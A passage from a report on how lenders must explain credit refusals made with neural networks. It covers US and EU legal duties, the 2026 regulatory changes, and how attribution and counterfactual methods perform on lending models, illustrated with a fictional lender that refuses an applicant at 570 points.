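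The commentary's examples also suggest that a "factor" is a fact about the applicant that a lender could find in a file, such as length of residence, age of automobile or unpaid debts, rather than a concept that a model learned. So the most natural reading of Regulation B requires the lender to name inputs, and a list of internal features would not be a substitute.

### Key factors behind a credit score

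The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates credit bureaus and the firms that use their reports, also requires a separate list of the "key factors" that lowered an applicant's credit score. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports*, a lender that refuses someone partly because of a credit report must disclose any credit score it used, along with this list.

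The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines the key factors in a credit score as all relevant elements or reasons that adversely affected the score "for the particular individual", listed in order of their effect. The list can contain at most four factors, plus the number of recent enquiries about the person's credit if that also lowered the score. A credit score can come from any "statistical tool or modeling system" that a lender uses to predict default, a definition broad enough to include a neural network.

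This wording is stricter than Regulation B's because it requires a ranking. An American credit bureau also has to work out what lowered the particular person's score, so it can't report only average effects, which the SCHUFA judgments might allow. But the statute doesn't specify how to measure an effect, so two bureaus could rank the same factors differently.

Key factors explain the credit score, but a lender may have refused the applicant for another reason. For example, it can turn down someone with an excellent score whose income is too low for the loan. A list of key factors therefore does not satisfy ECOA, and the lender must also state its own reasons.

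### The withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender cannot use a model if the model's complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added in a footnote that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

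In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in its sample forms if the checklist did not include the real reason. In one example, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession. The lender could not write "insufficient projected income", even if it believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. The CFPB wanted the lender to name the profession, which the applicant can recognise and dispute. The example is useful for neural networks because a network might well form an internal feature for expected earnings from an applicant's profession.

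The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute, the regulation and the official commentary remain in force, and the CFPB did not change § 1002.9 when it amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026. An examiner can still object to an inaccurate reason because the commentary requires accuracy and makes no exception for complex models. But the withdrawal removed the agency's explicit warning about approximate explanations. A lender that relies on an approximate explanation can now argue that no current federal guidance requires it to validate the method, although it remains liable if the reasons are wrong.

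### The end of the effects test

Until July 2026, Regulation B also allowed that a lending practice might be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and Regulation B called it the effects test. If a neutral practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, the lender had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. These claims suited opaque models because the claimant could start from the lender's decisions and never had to look inside the network.

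The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed the disparate-impact test, effective 21 July. The CFPB now holds that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination, mainly because of the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as making a home "unavailable" to someone. The CFPB argues that ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, contains no such phrase.

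The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Critics cited a 1976 Senate report that said courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also pointed out that the Supreme Court had accepted disparate impact under section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which has no language about effects either. This objection is strong because that section is worded much like ECOA. The CFPB replied that section 805 also contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has nothing comparable.

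Under the new commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of those characteristics. A proxy is an input or internal feature that stands in for a characteristic such as race or sex. This wording requires evidence of what someone at the lender intended, as well as evidence that the model uses a proxy.

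Intention is hard to test for in a neural network, because training can produce an internal proxy for ethnic origin without anyone asking for it or noticing it. On the CFPB's reading, that alone does not appear to violate ECOA. The case is harder if the lender's own staff discover the proxy and keep using the model. A claimant could argue that the lender now applies the proxy intentionally, and the lender could reply that it merely tolerates a side effect of an accurate model. Lenders therefore have a reason not to examine their models, since a lender that never does so avoids this argument.

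Under the commentary, a statistically sound scoring system also may not use any protected characteristic other than age "as a variable". If a network infers an applicant's sex from other data and lowers the score because of it, a claimant could argue that the network uses sex as a variable. But the passage was plainly written for scorecards, where a variable is a column of data, and a court might not extend it to a network's internal features.

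Commenters told the CFPB that intent would be especially hard to prove for AI-driven models. The agency answered that proxies and pretexts remain unlawful and that disparate-impact liability could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit. It declined to specify what evidence would prove intent. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race or sex statistically to check their own decisions.

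Two non-profit groups and two consultancies that test lending models sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026. One of them, the National Fair Housing Alliance, argues that the rule increases the danger from lenders' algorithms. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs also claim the rule is invalid because of how the CFPB's acting director was appointed. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, and the blog expects the losing side to appeal.

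### State law

Lenders still have reasons to measure the effects of their models. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to keep doing disparate-impact analysis, because they can still be held liable under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Investigators did not need interpretability research to find this factor, because it was a named input. Under the CFPB's new commentary, a similar federal claim would require proof that someone chose or used the college default rate in order to disadvantage those applicants.

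Colorado and California have written broader rules on automated decisions. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision in areas such as lending and employment, including how and how much an AI system had contributed. Legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026 while they negotiated changes, so a regulator should rely on the current statute, not the 2024 text.

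California's privacy agency took a more European approach in regulations it completed in 2025. When a business lets automated technology replace human judgment in a significant decision, the person affected can ask for information about the logic the technology applied to their data. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. But California's privacy act exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover, so the new right may add little for an ordinary loan application.

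### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have their own reasons to ask whether anyone understands a model. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. A bank assesses conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened, for instance whether the borrowers it rated as safe repaid their loans. Ongoing monitoring shows whether the model still works as customers and markets change. Where a bank can't practically evaluate a model's theoretical construction, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models. It does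 not specify which measures to use or how good their results should be.

The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the seller withholds the code. However, a bank can pass every part of validation and still send applicants the wrong reasons, because validation is mainly meant to protect the bank from bad decisions and financial loss. A model can predict defaults very well even if the software that writes its refusal notices lists the wrong factors.

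The guidance also has little legal force. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain in scope. The guidance therefore covers a network that scores twenty columns of data but probably not a language model that reads bank statements, even though superposition is likely to be worse in the language model.

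In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, promises a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative models. The same bulletin rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

### The American and European duties compared

Suppose the lender with the invented scorecard refuses the same applicant in Ohio and in Austria. The Ohio notice could consist of two phrases, "length of credit history" and "payment history". It would not have to mention the scorecard's other two factors, the pass mark, or what the applicant could have done differently. In Austria, if the refusal was fully automated, the applicant could ask for an intelligible account of how the lender reached the decision, and might learn how much a change in the data would have altered the result.

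American law requires less explanation, but its requirement is easier to enforce. It covers refusals by people as well as by machines, and lenders must either send the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. An examiner can test a short list of reasons directly, by checking whether the model used each factor and whether an omitted factor mattered more. It takes more judgment to decide whether an account of a model's logic is "meaningful". Both systems require an accurate explanation of the model that made the decision.

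EU and US law could lead to different results for the pair of lenders whose networks give identical scores. Under the mechanism reading of the GDPR, the lender whose network uses an internal stand-in for ethnic origin would have to mention that stand-in. In the United States, if "factors" means inputs, both lenders could send the same notice. An American applicant who suspected a stand-in would have to bring a discrimination claim instead, and under the CFPB's current rule would need evidence about the lender's intentions as well as its network.

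## Turning a legal duty into claims that can be tested

Before testing an explanation, an examiner needs to know which parts of the system could contain superposed features and exactly what the lender is claiming. The examiner can usually learn both from documents and interviews, without experimenting on the model.

### Where superposition can occur

A lender's system often has several stages, so describing it by the last one ("a scorecard", "a neural network") can mislead. It is safer to trace the data from the applicant's file to the decision and ask whether a person defined each number that one stage passes to the next. An auditor can check "missed payments in the past 24 months" against the file, but a number whose meaning emerged in training may have no definition to check, and it may combine several features.

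In the simplest design, every input has a name, and the model is a scorecard or a set of boosted trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use) exceeds 50%, and ends in a number. Boosting adds the numbers from many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The total can be hard to follow, because the effect of one input may depend on several others, but the trees contain no layer of learned features and therefore no superposition.

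This is probably still the usual design. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, write that most lenders' systems reduce transaction histories to hand-made inputs and then train models such as boosted trees on them. European supervisors found a similar pattern in mid-2025, in workshops with 13 banks that used AI. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that ten of them used it for credit scoring. Those ten were about two-thirds of the large banks that had reported such a system in production, which implies about fifteen in all. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, write that the banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring and kept neural networks mainly for fraud detection, but warn against generalising from so small a sample.

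### Networks that summarise transactions

In a newer design, a neural network summarizes a customer's transaction history as a list of numbers, which engineers call an embedding. A scorer then uses this list, often alongside named inputs.

The most detailed example comes from Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with 135 million customers. Its system, nuFormer, converts each transaction into tokens for the direction of the payment, the amount (in one of 21 bands), the date and the words of the description. A network with 330 million parameters learns to predict the next token in a customer's history. Its activation at the last token, a list of 1,024 numbers, serves as the summary of that history. Another network processes 291 named inputs, such as credit bureau scores and average spending. A final network combines the two results and predicts whether the customer will be 65 days late on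 a payment six months later.

Braithwaite and colleagues, who work at Nubank, report that nuFormer beat the bank's boosted trees by 1.25% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks risky customers above safe ones, about three times the gain from a typical upgrade. nuFormer is now used in credit decisions for more than 100 million people in one market. In June 2026, Nubank's *CTO details AI transformation strategy built on data* (2026) described it as live in the bank's largest credit segment in Brazil and expanding to personal loans, Mexico and Colombia. Euromoney's *Latin America's best digital bank 2026* (2026) reports that Nubank also has conditional approval for a national bank in the United States. If Nubank uses nuFormer there, it will have to find principal reasons in a system of this kind.

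Nubank's engineers found that the network made many hand-made transaction inputs redundant, and that they could remove 90% of these without losing accuracy. Removing them makes refusals harder to explain. A lender can put "average spending over three months" in a notice, but once it drops that input, the information remains only in the network's summary. Named inputs still matter, though. In a smaller experiment, a model with only the named inputs did 0.96% worse than the combined system, while one with only the summary did 2.83% worse.

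The scorer that uses a summary can look reassuringly simple. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that the financial company Revolut built with the chipmaker Nvidia, using 26 million users' records of payments, in-app navigation and messages. For credit scoring and other tasks, the researchers could train a plain linear model on the network's summaries. Such a model has one weight per input, like a scorecard, but its inputs have no names. Nubank also tried feeding summaries to boosted trees, so a lender that truthfully reports using boosted trees may still be feeding them a neural network's output.

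Superposition is likely in these networks for the same reason as in language models. PRAGMA has about 28,000 tokens for the values in customers' records, but at most 1,024 numbers per activation. Both papers measure how well the finished summaries predict, which doesn't establish whether the summaries also store more concepts than they have numbers.

Nubank is the clear case of a lender using this design at scale. The PRAGMA results come from tests on past data, so they don't show that Revolut lends this way. The network may also belong to another company. For example, the card company Visa built the payment model in *TREASURE* (2025), and that model can supply summaries to other applications.

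### Language models that read the file

A language model could also read an applicant's bank statements, payslips and letters and recommend a decision. Such a model may have no named inputs, and superposition can affect every layer between the text and the recommendation. The model can write out reasons for its recommendation, but those reasons are also output and may not reflect the computation that produced it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch as a known type of failure.

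None of the banks in the ECB's workshops reported using generative AI for credit scoring. They cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. Nubank's experiments suggest another reason, since predictions got slightly worse and training took 3.7 to 9 times as long when its engineers replaced their own transaction network with open general-purpose language models.

The workshops ended in August 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology. More recently, the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 100 financial firms. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. The figures cover finance as a whole, so they only roughly indicate that few lenders let a language model decide alone.

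A language model can influence lending without making a recommendation. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists summarising documents among banks' uses of general-purpose AI. If a loan officer relies on such a summary, the officer could refuse the loan because the model left out a fact. An examiner should treat that model as part of the decision, even if the bank classifies it as office software.

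The number of lenders using each design is not known. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts the use of AI in credit risk modelling at 54% but does not separate the designs. The EBA's spring 2026 questionnaire for banks offered "deep learning" as an answer, but that would cover both a network with twenty named inputs and one that summarises transactions. Lenders may not be able to say which design they use, since only 24% of firms in the UK survey said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they got from other companies.

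### A refusal at 570 points

Marlow Credit, a fictional lender with a pass mark of 600, has refused an applicant who scored 570. A small neural network, the scorer, calculates the score from 67 numbers. Three are the applicant's missed payments, credit utilisation and income. The other 64 are a summary, produced by another neural network, of two years of the applicant's transactions.

Suppose coordinate 41, the 41st of the summary's 64 numbers, is 0.1 for this applicant and averages 0.6 among people Marlow approves. Changing it to 0.6 raises the score from 570 to 582. It is therefore true that coordinate 41 was low and that this reduced the score, but that is not a reason in law. The applicant cannot recognise the number, check it against their bank statements or dispute it, so citing it fails the European requirement of an intelligible explanation. It is also not a specific reason under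 American law if a "factor" has to be a fact about the applicant.

Coordinate 41 may respond to several unrelated features, such as irregular wages and a certain kind of purchase, so Marlow cannot solve this by finding a good name for the coordinate.

The coordinate's effect also depends on an arbitrary choice of which numbers the summary contains. If the summary has only two numbers, a and b, and the scorer computes 10a + 20b, an applicant with a = 3 and b = 1 gets 30 + 20 = 50 points. Engineers could instead have the summary contain the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b, and have the scorer compute 15s − 5d. Every applicant would keep the same score, including this one, who would have s = 4 and d = 2 and get 60 − 10 = 50 points. But d would lower this applicant's score, whereas a and b both raised it.

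The same rewriting works for Marlow's scorer, because a neural network first takes weighted sums of its inputs. Marlow could scramble all 64 coordinates and adjust the weights to match, and no applicant's score would change. A statement about coordinate 41 therefore describes one way of writing the system down. A usable reason must refer to something that stays the same when the coordinates change, such as the transactions themselves.

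### Seven kinds of claim

Marlow's explanation could contain several assertions that need quite different evidence. They fall into seven types:

- **Data used:** "We used your transactions from the past two years."
- **Main reasons:** "Your credit utilisation and missed payments counted most against you."
- **Change in result:** "We would have approved you if your utilisation had been below a stated level."
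- **Presence:** "The model represents gambling payments, and they affect its scores."
- **Mechanism:** "The network detects falling wages, and the scorer penalises them more when utilisation is high."
- **Absence:** "The model does not use ethnic origin."
- **Completeness:** "These reasons leave nothing important out."

The legal phrases do not correspond perfectly to these types, but most have a natural counterpart:

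| Legal phrase or duty | Claim | Evidence it needs | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which personal data the firm used (GDPR) | Data used | Records of what enters every stage, including the summary network | No |
| "Specific reasons" (ECOA); "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act) | Main reasons | The effect of each factor on this applicant's score, against a stated comparison | No for inputs; yes for learned concepts |
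| How far a change in the data would have altered the result (Court of Justice) | Change in result | The real system's score for the altered file | No |
| "Function as proxies" (Regulation B) | Presence | Signs of the concept in the activations, and an intervention that changes scores | No if the proxy is an input; yes if it is an internal feature |
| "The procedure and principles actually applied" (Court of Justice) | Mechanism | Evidence for each step and for the links between steps | Yes, except for an outline of the stages |
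| No protected characteristic "as a variable" (Regulation B); limits on sensitive data (GDPR) | Absence | A search that would have found the characteristic if the model used it in any form | No for direct inputs; yes for internal features |
| Every principal reason (Regulation B) | Completeness | The share of the shortfall that the listed reasons leave unexplained | No for inputs; yes for learned concepts |

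The row on procedure and principles follows the mechanism reading of European law. Under the functional reading, the same phrase requires at most the first three claims in the table.

Even for the rows marked "no" in the last column, a tester needs to run the whole system. If Marlow lets an auditor alter only the 67 numbers that enter the scorer, the auditor can raise coordinate 41 but cannot find out what would have happened if a wage payment had arrived on time. To find that out, the auditor must be able to change the transactions, have the network make a new summary and score the result.

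The claims also differ in how much searching they require. Marlow can establish that the model represents gambling payments by finding one such feature and showing that it affects scores. Establishing that the model does not use ethnic origin requires ruling out every form in which the network might have stored that information. Firms can easily go from "we found no feature for ethnic origin" to "the model does not use ethnic origin" without noticing that the second claim follows only if the search could not have missed such a feature.

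### General documents and individual reasons

A common mistake at this stage is to answer a question about one refusal by describing the model in general. Suppose the applicant asks Marlow why it refused them, and Marlow replies that its model uses payment history, credit utilisation, income and account activity, that payment history is generally the most important, and that an independent team validates the model every year. All of this may be true without explaining the refusal. If the applicant has no missed payments, for example, payment history did not count against them.

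An examiner can often spot the mistake by asking whether Marlow would have sent the same reply to every refused applicant. If so, the reply cannot explain why this applicant scored 570. It may still satisfy Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which require general information in advance.

According to *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute separates explanations of a process from explanations of an outcome. It also separates "global" accounts of a model's overall behaviour from "local" accounts of a single result. Marlow's reply covers the process and the model's global behaviour, but the applicant asked for a local explanation of an outcome.

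Firms can make this mistake in good faith. The ECB found that banks had no common understanding of what "explainability" means. Most said they could explain in detail how their AI systems reach decisions, citing expert reviews of the model's parameters, regular monitoring and measurements of how much each input contributes. Only the measurements can give an applicant reasons, and only if the bank makes them for that applicant's file. At some banks, the "human in the loop" only explains the credit decision to customers who ask. Without results for the individual case, that employee can pass on little except the general document.

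The opposite mistake is to use one case to support a claim about the whole model. Marlow might change the applicant's first name, find that the score stays at 570 and conclude that the model does not use ethnic origin. The test shows only that this change of name did not affect this applicant's score. Both runs used the same two years of transactions, from which the network could have inferred ethnic origin.

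## Giving reasons for one decision from inputs and outputs

Marlow must still explain to its refused applicant why they scored 570. It can do this by changing the applicant's file, running the whole system again and comparing the scores, without looking inside either of its networks. The hard part is deciding which changes to make and how to turn the new scores into a few accurate reasons.

### Dividing a shortfall between two inputs

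Attribution methods need a baseline, a set of values that the tester substitutes for the applicant's own. If Marlow replaces the applicant's missed payments and credit utilisation with the averages for approved applicants, and leaves the rest of the file alone, the score rises to 640. Marlow then puts the applicant's own values back, separately and together. It does the same with the averages for applicants who barely passed:

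| The applicant's own values in the file | Baseline: average approved applicant | Baseline: applicants who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 640 | 610 |
| Missed payments only | 620 | 600 |
| Utilisation only | 630 | 590 |
| Both | 570 | 570 |
| **Share of missed payments** | **−40** | **−15** |
| **Share of utilisation** | **−30** | **−25** |

Compared with the average approved applicant, missed payments alone lower the score by 20 points and utilisation alone lowers it by 10, but together they lower it by 70. The other 40 points are lost only when both problems are present, so it is not obvious which input they should be attributed to.

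The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could enter. If missed payments enter first, the score falls from 640 to 620, a loss of 20. If they enter after utilisation, it falls from 630 to 570, a loss of 60. Their share of the drop is the average, 40 points. Utilisation lowers the score by 10 points if it enters first and 50 if it enters second, so its share is 30.

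In general, let v(S) be the score when the inputs in a set S have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline values. The share of input i is the average, over all possible orders, of

v(S with i added) − v(S)

where S contains the inputs that enter before i. The shares always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score, and an input that never affects the score gets zero.

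Marlow's 67 inputs can form about 150 quintillion different sets, so software has to estimate the shares or use shortcuts. SHAP is the best-known package. Lenders with neural networks tend to use a relative of the Shapley value called Integrated Gradients, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit research group FinRegLab drew up from discussions with American banks. Integrated Gradients gradually moves all the inputs from the baseline to the applicant's values and adds up each input's effect along the way.

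When Marlow switches to the baseline of applicants who barely passed, the main reason changes from missed payments to utilisation, just as changing the comparison group changed the reasons from the invented scorecard. Neither result is a mistake, because the first describes how the applicant differs from a typical customer and the second describes how they differ from someone who only just got a loan.

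Lenders use different baselines. FinRegLab reports that many SHAP tools compare applicants with a random sample of the model's development data, and that many lenders override this and use approved applicants instead. Others use everyone who applied, or measure how far the applicant fell below the highest possible score. A lender that can choose the baseline after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the less embarrassing reason. Regulators therefore have to set the baseline, or at least require each lender to set one in advance and use it for every applicant.

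Applicants who barely passed are a sensible default for comparison, because a refused person mostly wants to know what kept them from being approved. In Marlow's case the result also fits the pass mark of 600, because the applicant would have reached 600 with that group's average utilisation but only 590 with its average record of missed payments.

### Inputs that move together

Many inputs in lending data overlap, such as late payments in the past 30 days and late payments in the past 90 days. This overlap makes it harder to decide what to substitute for a missing input.

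A model might use only utilisation, giving 640 points if it is low and 600 if it is high, on data where everyone with high utilisation also has a short credit history. The conditional version of the Shapley value fills in missing inputs with the values that usually accompany the inputs already included. Once the short history is included, it fills in high utilisation, and the score falls to 600. Each input gets a share of −20, even though the model never uses the length of the history. The interventional version fills in baseline values regardless of correlations, so utilisation gets the full −40.

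Under Regulation B, a lender can name only factors it actually scored, so only the interventional version is safe for a refusal notice. But this version requires scoring files no real person could have, such as one showing a credit card at its limit with no debt on it. The model's output for such a file may not mean much.

Attribution methods also divide a shared effect among overlapping inputs. In an example from FinRegLab, four measures of recent late card payments raise an applicant's predicted risk by 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, and four other attributes raise it by 0.1 each. A lender that lists the top four would give the same reason four times and omit the applicant's bankruptcy. If it first adds up the contributions by theme, late card payments get 0.7, utilisation 0.2, unsecured balances 0.1 and the bankruptcy 0.1, and the notice can list all four. Lenders can add Shapley values this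 way, but sums of other methods' results may not be meaningful.

A theorem also supports grouping. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Two equally accurate models can differ in which of two overlapping inputs they rely on more. A faithful ranking must then put a different input on top for each model, a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking must place one input above the other, so no ranking can meet all three requirements. A lender can avoid this problem by treating the two inputs as one reason and not ranking them.

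If a lender insists on ranking the reasons, it should give up on keeping the ranking stable across retrained models, because the law requires an account only of the model that made the decision. But the applicant may then get a different main reason after the lender retrains its model, even though nothing in their file has changed.

Grouping inputs can also hide information, since a reason such as "account activity" could cover almost anything. FinRegLab warns that correlation alone does not justify grouping two inputs. Its framework also describes how wording can make a reason false. Many models treat both very high and very low use of credit as risky, so "utilisation too high" would be wrong for some applicants who lost points on utilisation.

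### When methods contradict each other

Different attribution methods often give different reasons for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, named this problem and reported that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into it in their daily work.

Methods sometimes contradict each other because one is bad, but two sound methods can also do so because they measure different things. Suppose a model gives a score of 640 at 20% utilisation, 600 at 75% and 610 at 80%. For an applicant at 80%, with a baseline of 20%, the Shapley share of utilisation is −30. LIME, which uses only slightly altered versions of the applicant's file, would show the score rising with utilisation. Both results are correct, but if the applicant took the −30 as advice and cut their utilisation to 75%, they would lose another 10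 points.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, shows how general this is. The theorems cover any method whose shares add up to the whole gap and whose shares for a sum of two models equal the sum of the shares for each. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are both such methods. A model can have any shares that such a method reports and still behave in any way near the applicant's file. Someone who sees only the shares therefore can't do better than random guessing at whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the score.

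This is a worst case over very flexible models. A lender can rule it out for utilisation by constraining its model so that higher utilisation never improves an applicant's result. Otherwise, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, it can work out exactly what it wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. To find out whether lower utilisation would help, Marlow should score the file with utilisation at 75%, 70%, 65% and so on.

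*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that different explanation methods agree about it more often. This would make notices more uniform, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because two methods with the same fault will also agree.

### How the tools performed on lending models

The best public evidence on accuracy comes from Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a joint project of FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. They used American credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train several models, from a logistic regression with a few inputs to a neural network with hundreds. They counted anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as refused. Five technology companies then used their tools to name four drivers of the decision for each of 3,000 refused applicants. The researchers added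 four open-source tools of the same kinds.

Nobody knew the true drivers, so the researchers tested the named ones indirectly. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four drivers and checked whether the model approved that person. If it did, something other than the four drivers must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they improved the four drivers and checked whether the refusal turned into an approval. These are the average results for complex models:

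| How the tool chose four drivers | Neighbours approved (lower is better) | Refusals reversed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, most harmful inputs first | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

So SHAP's drivers had a real connection with the refusals, while LIME's did little better than chance, beating random drivers only about half the time in the perturbation test. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where its drivers reversed more refusals than SHAP's. A lender that validated LIME on an old scorecard would have learned little about how it performs on a neural network.

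The results also depended on whether tools using SHAP considered the sign of each input's share, which shows whether the input helped or hurt the applicant. With tools that ranked inputs by the size of their shares and ignored the sign, the model approved between 15% and 24% of the neighbours. Such a tool can list something that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. An examiner can catch this immediately by asking for the signs.

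Changing the four drivers that the best tool identified reversed only 15% of refusals in the complex models. Each of the models' several hundred inputs had a small effect, and many of the applicants were far above the 10% limit. Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies to find each applicant a path to approval within a year. For complex models, a few changes were often not enough unless they were impractically large.

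The neighbour test probably overstates how well the tools work. Two people who match on four inputs tend to match on many correlated ones too, so a tool can pass by naming inputs that are only correlated with the real causes. All the inputs were columns of bureau data, so the results are weak evidence about a system like Marlow's. But one finding should apply there too. The better tools often picked different inputs for the same applicant, but most of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers compared families of inputs, such as mortgage delinquencies, instead of single columns.

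### What would have changed the result

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. Software searches for the smallest change to the file that would change the result. The explanation can be a single sentence that most people understand, and anyone who can run the system can check it.

But many such sentences are true at once. Marlow's applicant would have passed with either the missed payments of the average approved applicant (630 points) or that person's utilisation (620 points). Huang and Grote (2026) call this the Rashomon problem in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Choosing the smallest change does not solve it, because someone has to decide whether €200 of monthly income is a larger change than five percentage points of utilisation. A lender can use that freedom to pick the true sentence that suits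 it best.

Many true sentences are also useless as advice. An applicant cannot become three years younger, and a payment missed last spring will stay on Marlow's file until it is 24 months old. Utilisation is easier to change, but the result depends on how the applicant does it. Blattner and colleagues give the example of someone who pays down a credit card and takes out a personal loan instead, which could cancel much of the benefit. If Marlow's applicant paid the card off from savings, the transfer would appear among the transactions and alter the 64-number summary.

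"With utilisation of 45% we would have approved you" therefore describes the effect of editing the applicant's file, not of an action the applicant takes. To test an action, Marlow would have to change every input the action would affect and run both networks again. Even then, the result would apply only to the model that made the decision, which Marlow may have replaced by the time the applicant reapplies. A regulator who wants applicants to get advice should ask for the effect of a realistic action, and should expect that for some people no such action exists.

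An applicant who thinks the lender discriminated and wants to challenge the decision needs a different counterfactual from one who wants to do better next time. Huang and Grote point out that the most useful counterfactuals for a challenge concern things a person cannot change, such as "you would have got an interview if you were white". They also have to cover combinations of characteristics, because a model might treat a Black woman worse than a white man even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. Five characteristics already give 31 combinations to check.

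### Whether the reasons can show that a decision was wrong

The Court of Justice wants explanations to help people contest decisions, but several papers from 2026 argue that popular explanation methods do this badly. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider a rejected loan applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. Even if she is right to think this is an obvious mistake, it proves only that the model is inaccurate for some application similar to hers, and the refusal could still be correct.

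They prove similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts sufficient to keep the decision the same in nearly all similar files. All these methods describe what the model does. They can't show whether the decision was right, because that depends on whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence:

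- **Wrong data.** The applicant shows that the file contains an error and that the system approves the corrected file.
- **Neglected evidence.** The applicant submits relevant facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job.
- **Conflicting models.** The lender trains many equally good models and reports how many of them would have approved the applicant.

If Marlow retrained its scorer 100 times from different random starts, and 65 versions refused the applicant while 35 approved, at least 35 would be wrong about this person, whichever decision the data support. Unless Marlow has a good reason to think the version it uses is better than the rest, the refusal seems partly due to luck.

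The paper argues that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. That is plausible for errors in the data and for the chance to submit new facts. The argument looks weaker for conflicting models after the German ruling that people have no right to learn how scientifically sound a scoring model is.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and claims that explanations produced after a decision can't support a real challenge, because they have no formal connection with the reasoning behind it. This criticism is fair for methods that explain a simple imitation of the model, and FinRegLab likewise advises lenders not to write refusal notices from a second, simpler model. But the criticism is wrong about counterfactuals that the lender has checked, since these show what the deployed system does with a different file.

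Huang and Grote are more hopeful because they think an explanation can support a challenge without proving that the decision was wrong. It only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells the applicant what ratio would have been low enough, and she calculates that hers is already lower, she has found the error. But she is lucky to get that particular explanation. It would be easier for the bank to show her the data and ask whether they are correct.

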